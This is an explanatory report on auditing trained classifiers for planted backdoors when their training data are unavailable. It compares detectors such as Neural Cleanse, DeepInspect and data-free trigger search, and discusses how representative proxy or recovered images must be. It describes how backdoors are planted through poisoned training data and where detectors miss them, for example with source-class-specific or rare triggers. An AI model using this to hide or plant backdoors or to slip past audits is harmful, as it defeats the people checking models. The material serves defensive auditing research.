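# Testing a trained model with synthetic data when its training data is unavailable

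## What proxy data are and what they have to represent

Users usually receive a trained machine-learning model as a file of numerical weights or an online service that answers queries, while the training data stay with the developer. Some questions about a model nevertheless seem to require those data. A hospital may want to know whether somebody planted a hidden fault in an image classifier before selling it. A publisher may want to know whether a language model was trained on its books, and an auditor may want to know whether a model has an objective that its ordinary answers hide.

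Proxy data are inputs that testers use when they cannot obtain a model's training data. They may be images recovered from the model itself, random noise, photographs from an unrelated collection, the output of another generator, or text that a language model has memorised. Their usefulness depends on how representative they are, meaning how far they share the properties of the missing data that a given test depends on. Those properties vary from test to test, so a proxy image can work perfectly well in one test despite looking nothing like the missing data, or invalidate another despite looking real to a person.

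### Who tests a model without its data

The need for proxy data comes from how people buy and share models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two ways a stranger's model can end up in a product. A company may send its dataset to a cloud provider and get trained weights back, or an engineer may download a ready-made model and adapt it. In the first case, the company still owns the data, but the outside firm it hires to check the model may not have them. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such a firm. The test works on classifiers built from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The auditor gets only the weights, a list of classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the task.

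Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FREEEAGLE*, considered the maintainer of a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, or of a marketplace such as the one Amazon Web Services runs. Uploaders often send a trained model without validation data, and the maintainer has to decide whether to distribute it. Even substitute data are hard to gather for some tasks. They give the example of a classifier that diagnoses a rare disease from images, which are hard to obtain because of patients' privacy.

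Governments have the same difficulty. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find hidden manipulations in AI models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme concentrated on inspecting the finished model because many organisations take models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

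Privacy is one reason the data are missing. Chen, Fu and colleagues observed in *DeepInspect* that training data contain users' personal information and so are not normally released with the model. Commercial secrecy is another reason, and it has been growing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores large developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

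Downloads have also shifted away from models with disclosed training data. On Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, these accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Even a model described as "open" may have undisclosed training data. An open-weight release provides the weights, while an open-source release in the strict sense also lets outsiders access the training data or reproduce the training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) classified 27 of 41 base language model releases as weights-only. The releases were a selection, so the ratio doesn't estimate the share across the whole market, but anyone testing one of those 27 has to use some kind of proxy.

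### Backdoors, access and error rates

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier of US traffic signs by adding altered images with false labels to its training set. The model's accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%, but it labelled a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Here the sticker is the trigger, and the speed-limit label is the target class, which is the label a backdoored classifier gives to inputs containing the trigger. The backdoor persisted after Gu and colleagues retrained the network for Swedish signs, where the trigger reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

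Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the validation photographs don't include the sticker that triggers it, and the tester doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. In experiments this rate commonly exceeds 95%, so an attacker can rely on the backdoor to work.

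A tester's options depend equally on access to the model and the supply of real samples. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can read its internal values, and so can compute how a slight change to one pixel would shift each output. With black-box access, the tester sees only the outputs. A data-free test uses no real samples, and a data-limited test uses a few, perhaps one per class.

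A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good models that it wrongly flags. The false positive rate tends to get less attention than it deserves. If a site has 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will flag nine of the ten bad models and about 500 good ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged models will be bad. Many papers instead report a single figure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

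### Neural Cleanse, a detector for testers who have real images

Later work most often starts from, or disputes, the method in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). It assumes that the tester has white-box access and a set of correctly labelled samples. These are clean data, which in this report means real samples from the training distribution that carry no trigger.

Trigger inversion uses an optimiser to search for a small input change that sends many inputs to one class. In a sound classifier, forcing pictures of every other class into the class "speed limit" takes a large alteration, enough to obscure what each picture shows. In a backdoored classifier, the attacker's sticker alone sends any picture to the target class, so the smallest alteration that works can be no larger than the sticker, which attackers keep small to avoid notice. The tester therefore looks for a class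 that an unusually small alteration can reach.

The procedure starts with a formula for pasting a possible trigger onto an image. At every pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

x is the original colour, Δ is the colour of the trigger pattern, and m is a mask value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the pattern shows. The pixel is unchanged when m is 0 and fully replaced by the pattern when m is 1. Real triggers mostly use 0 or 1, but intermediate values let an optimiser adjust the mask gradually.

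For a candidate class t, the optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over all the clean images. The model's prediction for the altered image is f(x′), and ℓ is a loss that shrinks as that prediction approaches t. The term |m| adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the overwritten pixels, and λ sets how heavily size weighs against success. The procedure adjusts λ along the way so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t. The result is one number, the size of the smallest trigger that the search could find for that class. The tester repeats the search for every class; a classifier of 43 traffic signs yields 43 sizes.

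The last step asks whether one size is abnormally small. Take the median of all the sizes, then the distance of each size from that median, then the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its size is below the median. Medians work better than averages here because an average would shift towards the outlier that the tester is trying to find.

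The method correctly distinguished six backdoored models from their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had a class with an index above 3, while every clean model stayed below 2. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and the method was less accurate at identifying individual infected classes. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the index flagged the infected class along with 23 uninfected ones. The search also doesn't necessarily recover the attacker's trigger. For one face model, the original trigger was a square with a mask size of 3,481, but the optimiser found a different pattern of size 311 that activated the same backdoor.

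These experiments used the training images. Wang and colleagues report that held-out test images worked about as well, but those come from the same distribution as the training images. Chen and colleagues objected that, because training data is private, the method can't be used in many of the cases where people need it. They proposed recovering images by model inversion, in which an optimiser changes an input until the model assigns it a chosen class.

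Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. The main alternative, statistical analysis of the weights, needs no inputs but became much less effective on large architectures. Inversion is limited by its assumption that the trigger is small and consistent. It also requires the tester to try each candidate pattern on what their report calls "representative samples", and a tester without the training data has to decide what counts as representative.

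### The same detector with worse images

The result of a backdoor test depends heavily on the images used. In an invented example, a classifier has ten classes and a backdoor that makes it assign any image containing a trigger to one of them. A tester runs Neural Cleanse twice, once with real images and once with proxy images that the model assigns to their classes by only a narrow margin.

| | Real images | Fragile proxies |
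|---|---|---|
| Trigger size, target class | 20 | 20 |
| Trigger sizes, other classes | 76, 80, 84, 88, 90, 92, 96, 100, 104 | 18, 22, 26, 30, 34, 38, 42, 46, 50 |
| Median of all ten | 89 | 32 |
| Median absolute deviation | 8 | 10 |
| Index of the target class | 69 ÷ 11.86 ≈ 5.8 | 12 ÷ 14.83 ≈ 0.8 |
| Result at cutoff 2 | backdoor found | backdoor missed |

The model is the same in both columns, and so is the size of the trigger needed to reach the target class. Only the trigger sizes for the other classes differ. A small change is enough to make the model classify an image that barely counts as a stop sign as a yield sign or anything else, so the other classes' triggers shrink and the backdoor no longer stands out. Lowering the cutoff would not fix the test, because the class with a trigger size of 18 has an index of about 0.9, and any cutoff low enough to flag the real target would also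 flag that clean class.

Bad proxies can also make a sound model look faulty. If the proxies all happen to lean towards one class already, reaching that class might take a change of size 20, while reaching the others takes between 76 and 104. These are the numbers in the left-hand column, and they give an index of 5.8, which would lead the tester to reject the model.

### Three things "representative" can mean

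Statisticians have complained about the word "representative" for decades. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) starts from a 1979 survey in which William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller distinguished half a dozen uses of it. A representative sample could mean a miniature that keeps the population's proportions, a typical specimen, or a collection with something from every part of the population. The 2022 paper adds the "copycat", synthetic data created to stand for a target population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) also distinguishes matching a population's proportions from covering every relevant group well enough to predict accurately for it. Three properties matter when testing a finished model, and a set of proxies can have any one of them without the others.

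The most obvious property is that the proxies resemble the missing data, as judged by a person or by some statistical measure. It is also the property people are most tempted to rely on, because anyone can glance at a generated stop sign and decide that it looks right.

The model should also respond to the proxies as it would to the real data. The fragile images in the example above might look like excellent road signs, but they fail as proxies because small changes can easily alter how the model classifies them. Researchers later measured this kind of instability directly in synthetic images. Neural Cleanse depends on the model's response far more than on the proxies' appearance, since it measures only distances to the model's decision boundaries.

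Jindal and colleagues provide good evidence that proxy data don't always have to resemble the training data. Their 1,000 images came from a public photo collection and shared no class with the 50 candidate labels under test. For each label, the method searches for a faint change, at most 4 out of 255 brightness steps at any pixel, that makes the model assign every one of these photographs to that label. It then compares the labels by how easy the search was and how often the change works on new photographs. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973. Almost any picture can reveal these backdoors because they fire on almost any picture, including ones far from the task.

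That result does not mean random photographs work for every purpose. Neural Cleanse, which the same researchers adapted to these models, scored an AUROC of 0.495, about the level of chance. It penalises the number of altered pixels and so searches for a small, bold patch, but several of these triggers spread faintly over the whole image, and suitable proxy data cannot correct that mismatch.

The remaining property is coverage, which means that the proxies include every kind of input on which the behaviour would appear. Fu and colleagues describe class-specific backdoors, in which the trigger works only on inputs from certain source classes. If a sticker affects only stop signs, a tester can run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. But if the proxies include no stop signs, the search that needs them has no images to run on, however realistic the other signs are and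 however confidently the model classifies them.

A faithful miniature of the population can fail in the same way because it keeps rare inputs rare. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard distinguish samples that mimic a population's distribution, as a miniature does, from samples that cover its range. The two differ wherever something is rare, since coverage, on their strong definition, requires at least one observation from each relevant part of the population, whatever the proportions.

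### How many probes are enough

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of inputs, then n random probes will meet it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs on 1 input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 probes has about a 9.5% chance of encountering it at least once. A tester would therefore miss it about nine times in ten and wrongly report a clean model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the number of probes needed to keep the chance of a miss below η as ln(1/η) ÷ p, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the behaviour occurs. A 95% chance of at least one encounter would take roughly 30,000 probes here, and the tester must still recognise the behaviour when it appears.

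This calculation assumes that the probes contain the relevant inputs at their natural rate, which proxy data do not guarantee. The make-up of the proxy set therefore matters far more here than its size. If the generator never produces relevant inputs, p is zero in the test, and so is the probability of triggering the behaviour, however many probes are used. If the tester raises the share of relevant inputs to 1 in 100, a thousand probes have a more than 99.99% chance of triggering the behaviour at least once.

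Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. The paper derives a lower bound on the error that such a mismatch can cause in estimates of risk. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs, which make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs but all inputs in use, and that the misbehaviour does the greatest possible harm. After 1,000 random probes, any estimate of the risk will, in the worst case, be off by at least about 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because a safe model and an unsafe one return identical outputs until a probe hits a trigger input.

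Rare behaviours matter in large-scale use, since a fault on 1 request in 10,000 occurs about a hundred times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviours that may be too rare to appear in testing by extrapolating from the test queries. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, track how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. This presumably cannot work for a kind of input that the test queries lack altogether, because there is no trend to extend.

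The alternative to random sampling is to search for inputs that cause severe failures, which is how *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes automated red teaming. How much a search gains depends on whether the model's earlier outputs give clues to the trigger. Srivastava considers a worst case in which a hash function scatters the triggering inputs with no pattern. A tester who chooses each query using all earlier answers then has at most a 10% chance of a hit in 1,000 tries, hardly better than the 9.5% from random probing. A sticker on a stop sign is a much easier target, because part of the sticker may already shift the model's output a little, and with white-box access an optimiser can use that shift to work towards the whole sticker.

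## Recovered images and random noise: the first detectors without training data

An optimiser can recover test images from a trained classifier, because the classifier's outputs show which inputs it associates with each class. Chen and colleagues used this idea to build a backdoor detector in 2019. In 2020, a second team built one that started from random noise instead of recovered images. Both teams reported almost perfect results, but in a much larger test in 2023, the noise-based detector missed most backdoors and, on one kind of model, nearly all of them.

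### DeepInspect: recovering images, then triggers

Chen and colleagues designed DeepInspect for a customer who knows the size of a model's input images and the number of its classes but has no data. The first step is model inversion, using an objective that Fredrikson and colleagues had published in 2015. For a class t, the optimiser looks for the image x that minimises

c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

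Here f(x; t) is the probability that the model gives to class t, and AuxInfo is an optional penalty for images that break a rule about how inputs should look. Suppose the model gives the starting image a 2% chance of being a stop sign. Without the optional term, the formula gives 0.98. Gradient descent lowers this value by adjusting the pixels little by little until the model is, say, 97% confident and the value is 0.03. DeepInspect repeats the search for every class. Chen and colleagues recovered five images per class in their timing experiments.

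The recovered images include every class, and the model assigns each one to the intended class. However, they may not resemble the missing data. Many images can bring the model's probability close to 1, including textures that mean nothing to a person, and only the optional penalty favours images that look like road signs. Five images also can't show much of the variety within a class.

The second step looks for triggers. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, which becomes slow when a model has thousands of them. DeepInspect instead trains one network, a conditional generator, to propose triggers for all classes. The generator takes some random numbers z and a class t, and its output G(z, t) is a pattern to add to a recovered image. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce fakes while a second network learns to spot them.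 In DeepInspect, the suspect model takes the place of the second network, and its weights stay fixed. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert

L_trigger falls as the model becomes more likely to assign the altered image to class t. L_pert is max(0, |G(z, t)| − threshold), where |G(z, t)| is the total size of the change, so it penalizes only changes larger than the threshold, which the tester sets. L_GAN is supposed to make the altered image indistinguishable from the original by pushing one of the suspect model's outputs towards 1. Chen and colleagues don't explain which output they mean, and an ordinary classifier has no output for "real" or "fake". They choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the generated triggers succeed at least 95% of the time.

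The last step compares trigger sizes across classes, much as Neural Cleanse does. Only an unusually small trigger is suspicious, so DeepInspect discards the classes above the median and measures the spread among those below it. It multiplies this spread by the usual factor of 1.4826 and flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median by more than twice the result.

### An error rate of zero, from five backdoored models

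Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored models and their clean counterparts. One recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, and another recognised 43 classes of German traffic signs from GTSRB. A third, a ResNet-18, sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The last two were face recognisers from the VGGFace project with 2,622 identities, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark trigger. The triggers worked on at least 97% of inputs. They ran every detection experiment ten times and reported averages. All five backdoored models scored above the cutoff of 2, with values from 3.15 to 6.91, and every clean model scored below it.

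The ten repeats show that the result doesn't depend much on the detector's random starting points. They provide little evidence about other models, because repeating a test on the same model doesn't add new models. A detector that misses 30% of backdoors would still catch five out of five about one time in six.

The justification for the cutoff is also weaker than it seems, because Chen and colleagues assume that the trigger sizes follow a bell curve. If they did, about 60 of the 2,622 classes in a clean face recogniser would have trigger sizes more than two standard deviations below the median by chance, and the detector would flag the model. It didn't, so the sizes must have had a shorter lower tail than a bell curve. The stated significance level of 5% therefore does not predict the false positive rate on other models.

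Further experiments gave DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse the same recovered images. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed square triggers of 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoor in MNIST models where a trigger could lead to any of three, five or seven target classes. DeepInspect found it with three and five targets but not with seven. MNIST has only ten classes, so with seven targets most classes are infected and there may be no outlier to find.

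Chen and colleagues also say that the two detectors performed about equally well with clean data, but they give no figures. If so, using recovered images worsened Neural Cleanse's results more than DeepInspect's, and the same proxies can be adequate for one test but poor for another. The images may not account for every missed trigger, though, because Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small triggers and a 16×16 square covers a quarter of a traffic-sign image.

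They do report how much real data helps repair. They retrained the backdoored models on recovered images, some of which carried generated triggers but had correct labels, and the triggers' success rate fell from at least 97% to between 7% and 10%. With clean data, it could fall to about 3%.

### Whether DeepInspect needs only black-box access

DeepInspect's full title calls it a "black-box" framework, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a third party could run it through a model's public interface. They argue that the method uses the model's confidence scores and no information about its internals. But Guo, Li and Liu (2021) pointed out in *AEVA* that DeepInspect is not strictly black-box, because it needs the model's parameters to train its generator.

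The objection is correct for the method as Chen and colleagues describe it. Both the inversion and the generator use gradient descent, which requires knowing how each pixel affects the model's output. A tester who sees only the scores has to estimate those effects by querying the model. A colour image of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so changing each one slightly in turn would take more than 150,000 queries for one step on one image. Randomly changing many pixels at once can give a rougher estimate with fewer queries, but Chen and colleagues describe no such procedure.

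Their follow-up, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still classes DeepInspect as black-box and acknowledges that DeepInspect's runtime rises significantly for large models. In the original experiments, DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on the ImageNet model and 9.7 times as fast on the face recognisers. It can slow down on large models and still be faster than Neural Cleanse, which has to repeat its search thousands of times on those models.

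Guo and colleagues estimated gradients using only the label that a model returned for each query, and they reported an accuracy of at least 86.7% across their tasks. But their tester also had 40 real validation images per class. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a detector that is also query-only but replaces gradients with simulated annealing, a form of random search. It too assumes limited data. DeepInspect therefore removed the need for data only for testers who have the weights or can make a very large number of queries.

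### One real image per class

Ren Wang and colleagues proposed two detectors for testers with white-box access in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020). (Neural Cleanse came from a different team, led by Bolun Wang.) Their data-limited detector needs as few as one real image per class. It looks for a shortcut inside the model and, unlike Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect, doesn't assess each class by the size of its trigger.

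For each candidate class k, the detector computes two kinds of change to the images. A universal perturbation is one pattern, pasted in the same place on every image, that makes the model mislabel images from all the other classes without changing its answers for images from class k. A per-image perturbation is computed separately for each image from another class and must make the model label that image as k. Both searches penalise the number of altered pixels.

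In a clean model, these two changes usually have little in common. The universal pattern only has to make the model wrong, so it may turn a dog into a cat and a lorry into a car, while the per-image changes all have to produce class k. If k is the target of a backdoor, the cheapest solution to both problems is something like the trigger. The detector checks for this by comparing the model's internal response to the two altered versions of each image:

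vᵢ = cos( r(xᵢ with the universal change), r(xᵢ with its own change) )

The function r gives the activations in the last hidden layer, and the cosine measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The detector takes the median or another percentile of these values over the images and flags class k if the result exceeds a threshold.

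Wang and colleagues tested 85 backdoored and 85 clean models of three architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (traffic signs) or nine classes of ImageNet. The detector's AUROC was between 0.99 and 1. Most of these tests used five images per class, but the GTSRB tests used two. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.96 with one image per class, 0.98 with two and 1 with five. One real image per class was therefore nearly enough to detect the backdoors, at least for triggers that work on any picture.

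A practical test would depend more on the threshold than these scores do. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector correctly identified 82 of the 85 backdoored models and 84 of the 85 clean ones. The appendix to *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* also reports results for a rule that needs no hand-set threshold and uses the median absolute deviation to look for an outlying class. With this rule, the detector caught 74 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 18 clean ones, a false positive rate of 21%. On the same models, Neural Cleanse caught 48 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 31 clean ones.

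A fixed threshold may not work on a new task, because similarity that is suspicious in a model with ten classes could be normal in a model with two. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, trained clean classifiers on two, four, six, eight and ten of the CIFAR-10 classes and found that the average similarity generally fell as the number of classes rose. With only two classes, each image has just one wrong answer, so the universal and per-image changes must both lead to it even without a backdoor.

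### Starting from noise

The data-free detector doesn't need an image from any particular class. It starts from seed images, which can be unrelated photographs or random noise, and looks for a change that strongly excites the last hidden layer. Wang and colleagues had reason to expect that a backdoor would respond. If a trigger works on any picture, some hidden units must react to it almost regardless of what else is there, and noise should serve as well as a photograph. For each seed, the optimiser maximises

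Σ wᵢ · rᵢ(x′) − λ · |m|

The altered seed x′ combines the seed with a pattern through a mask m, as in Neural Cleanse. The activation of hidden unit i is rᵢ, and the weights wᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The weights are also optimised, so the search can concentrate on the few units that respond most, and the tester doesn't have to guess which units belong to a backdoor. The second term penalises large masks.

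The search doesn't aim at any class. Only afterwards does the detector check where the change has led, by measuring how much it raised the score of each class k:

L_k = average over all seeds of [ f_k(x′) − f_k(x) ]

Here f_k is the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In one example, the changes raised the target class's logit by at least 600 on every seed in a backdoored model, while no class's logit rose by more than 10 in a clean model. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* reports that, with any threshold from 55 to 400, the detector caught more than 85% of the backdoored models and passed more than 90% of the clean ones. The recovered patterns often had the trigger's shape but a different colour or position.

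The main experiment used 1,000 seeds on ten backdoored and ten clean models, trained on CIFAR-10 or the nine ImageNet classes. The overall AUROC was 0.99 both with real validation images as seeds and with random noise. This is the best evidence that noise can be representative enough for this test, because only the seeds changed. But the sample was small. There are only 100 ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, so an AUROC of 0.99 amounts to ranking one pair in the wrong order.

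Weaker backdoors were harder to find. When Wang and colleagues poisoned so little of the training data that the trigger worked only 30% of the time, the AUROC fell to 0.70 for the data-free detector and 0.82 for the data-limited one. When the trigger worked 82% of the time, the AUROCs were 0.94 and 0.95. Real images seem to have helped mainly when the backdoor was weak, although the two detectors also differ in other ways. The data-free detector also had an AUROC of 0.92 on a set of 40 models, half of which had a backdoor from a clean-label attack, in which the attacker leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

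### The 2023 re-test

Fu and colleagues used the data-free detector as a baseline for FreeEagle, their own method for inspecting a model's inner layers. They ran the official code with its default settings on a far larger collection of about 200 clean models for each dataset and a similar number of backdoored ones for most kinds of trigger. In each setting, they took a random 30% of the models and chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. They then measured the detection rate on the remaining models and averaged the results over ten such splits.

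| Dataset and model | Patch | Blended image | Colour filter | Patch, some source classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | 76% | 32% | 90% | 18% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 23% | 8% | 31% | 19% |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | 5% | 23% | 0% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the share of backdoored models that the detector caught, at false positive rates between 1% and 5%. ImageNet-R means 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. A patch is a small block of pixels, a blended image is a faint picture mixed into the whole input, and the colour filter imitates an old photograph or, for MNIST, a photographic negative. The triggers in the first three columns work on inputs from any class. Across all models and attacks, the detector caught 11% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, which is not much better than flagging models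 at random.

Weak backdoors can't explain the failures. The patch triggers succeeded on more than 99% of inputs in all four settings, about as often as the strongest triggers in the original experiments. Fu and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse with the full training data, and it detected 90% of the CIFAR-10 models with patch backdoors without flagging any clean ones.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. An AUROC summarises every possible threshold, while a detection rate at 5% false positives describes only one, so the two can differ widely for the same detector. A detector that catches 76% of backdoored models at that false-positive rate could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.72 to almost 0.99, so the original result and the re-test may agree on ImageNet-R with patches. On GTSRB, the detection rate allows an AUROC between 0.22 and 0.96, which rules out a score of 0.99.

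The CIFAR-10 result is stranger. With patches, the detector flagged none of the backdoored models and 2% of the clean ones. Its AUROC could still have been as high as 0.98, but only if a few clean models had scored above every backdoored one and nearly all the other clean models had scored below the backdoored ones. That seems unlikely. More plausibly, some clean VGG-16 networks contain hidden units that respond strongly to an optimised pattern for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. A badly scaled threshold does not explain the result, since Fu and colleagues set a new one for each setting. This gave the detector an advantage, because a tester with a single unfamiliar model has no collection of clean models to set a threshold with.

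Fu and colleagues suspected that the detector's performance depended on the depth of the network, and suggested that deeper networks allow an optimiser to recover better input images. The detector did best on ResNet-50, with 50 layers, and much worse on GoogLeNet, with 22. But performance didn't always improve with depth, since the detector caught a few backdoors in the seven-layer MNIST network and practically none in the 16-layer VGG-16. The models also differed in almost everything besides depth. Each dataset in the table had its own architecture, and only the ResNet-50 models started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 models also took images of 224×224 pixels, while the CIFAR-10 images measure 32×32.

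Both studies used CIFAR-10, so the dataset alone can't explain why one reported an AUROC of 0.99 and the other a detection rate of zero. The architecture might, since the recovered triggers that Wang and colleagues show come from ResNet-50 models, but they don't name the architectures of the 20 models behind their scores. The two teams also used different triggers. The original ones were dots, crosses and triangles on the small images and watermarks on the ImageNet photographs. The detector penalises large masks, so it should do worst on triggers that change the whole picture. The result for the blended image on ImageNet-R fits this expectation, but the result for the colour filter doesn't, since the detector caught 90% of the models with that trigger.

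In the top row of the table, which gives the clearest comparison, the detection rate on ImageNet-R fell from 76% to 18% when the patch worked only on images from certain source classes. The architecture and type of trigger were the same. Fu and colleagues explain that the detector relies on finding a change that affects any input. Such a backdoor needs both the trigger and features of a source class, and random noise contains no such features, so using more noise would not fix the problem.

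The re-test doesn't show whether noise caused the detector's problem with backdoors that work on every class, because Fu and colleagues didn't run the same detector on the same VGG-16 models with real CIFAR-10 photographs as seeds. That comparison would have shown whether the problem came from the noise or from maximising neuron activation. Neural Cleanse's success doesn't show which was responsible, since it used a different search as well as real data.

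### A detector that worked with unrealistic digits

Xiang and colleagues tried one detector with both real and recovered images. They had designed it for classifiers with only two classes, where an outlier has no group of normal classes to stand out from. The detector judges each class separately, using a quantity they call expected transferability.

The detector finds a very small change that makes the model mislabel one image, then applies the same change to other images of that class and counts how many the model now mislabels. It repeats the search from different random starting points and averages the results over all the images. In a clean model, the change tends to work only on the image it was optimised for, while in a backdoored model it often resembles the trigger and works on nearly all the images in the class.

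For two random images of a class, let P_both be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the change transfers in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. The expected transferability is therefore

ET = P_both + ½ (1 − P_both − P_neither) = ½ + ½ (P_both − P_neither)

Xiang and colleagues flag a backdoor when ET exceeds one half, which happens when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. They don't need a collection of clean models to set this threshold.

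With 20 real images per class, the detector correctly classified all 20 backdoored and all 20 clean MNIST models, each of which distinguished two digits. Xiang and colleagues then replaced the real images with ones generated by a simplified version of DeepInspect's inversion. They started from a black image with a little random noise and changed the pixels until the model gave the chosen digit a probability above 0.9. They used no auxiliary penalty, and the results mostly didn't look like digits.

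The detector missed one target class, and another came close to the threshold. (Each backdoored model had one target, which makes 20 target classes; the appendix gives 60, apparently because it swaps the counts of target and non-target classes.) Otherwise, Xiang and colleagues found that the scores of target and non-target classes were further apart than with real digits. They offer two possible reasons. Two artificial images of the same class share few features, so without a backdoor, a change that works on one is less likely to work on the other, which lowers the scores of non-target classes. The artificial images may also lie far from anything the model associates with the other digit. Moving them there without the trigger would then take a large change, so the trigger would be the smallest change that works, which raises the scores of target classes.

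The second reason is the reverse of the problem with fragile proxies, which a small change can move into any class. If this reason is correct, an image that looks nothing like a digit can be a better probe than a real image of one, provided that small changes don't easily alter how the model classifies it. Xiang and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately. They chose MNIST because it is simple, and they expected more complicated images to require better inversion methods.

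## FreD: why realistic synthetic images are not enough

Inversion methods improved quickly after DeepInspect, mostly because researchers were studying them as privacy attacks. By 2022, an attacker with access to a face-recognition model could recover recognisable faces of people in its training data. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) asked whether such images could replace real ones in repairing a backdoored classifier, and which properties they would need. (Si Chen led this team; Huili Chen led the DeepInspect team.) Si Chen's team found that images could look almost perfect and still work badly for repair, because the model's response to them was unstable. Their method, FreD, recovers images that are both realistic and stable.

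The task here is removing a backdoor, not detecting one. The results still matter for detection, because both tasks start with a search for the trigger. Chen and colleagues used I-BAU, a removal method that several of them had helped to develop. It takes a set of labelled images and solves

min over θ of max over δ of the average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and δ is a single change that the method adds to every image x. The loss L is high when the model's prediction for the altered image differs from the correct label y. The maximisation searches for the change that causes the most errors, which should be something like the trigger. The minimisation then retrains the model to give the correct labels despite that change. If the search finds something other than the trigger, the retraining corrects the wrong fault, and a detector using the same images would measure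 the wrong pattern.

Chen and colleagues judged each repair by the model's accuracy on ordinary images and by the trigger's remaining success rate. The two must be read together, because a repair can stop the trigger from working by damaging the whole model. In one test on a face recogniser, the repair cut the trigger's success rate to 0.2% but also cut the accuracy to 2%, so the model could hardly recognise anyone.

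### Inversion through a pre-trained GAN

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the design that DeepInspect borrowed from, the generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D scores how much an image resembles the photographs in the GAN's training set. After enough training, most choices of z give a plausible picture. GAN-based inversion leaves both networks fixed and searches for the z that minimises

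L(f(G(z)), y) − D(G(z))

The first term falls as the suspect model f becomes more confident that the picture belongs to class y, and subtracting the discriminator's score rewards realistic pictures. DeepInspect could adjust every pixel freely, but a generator mostly produces pictures like those it was trained on, so the search can go wrong in far fewer ways.

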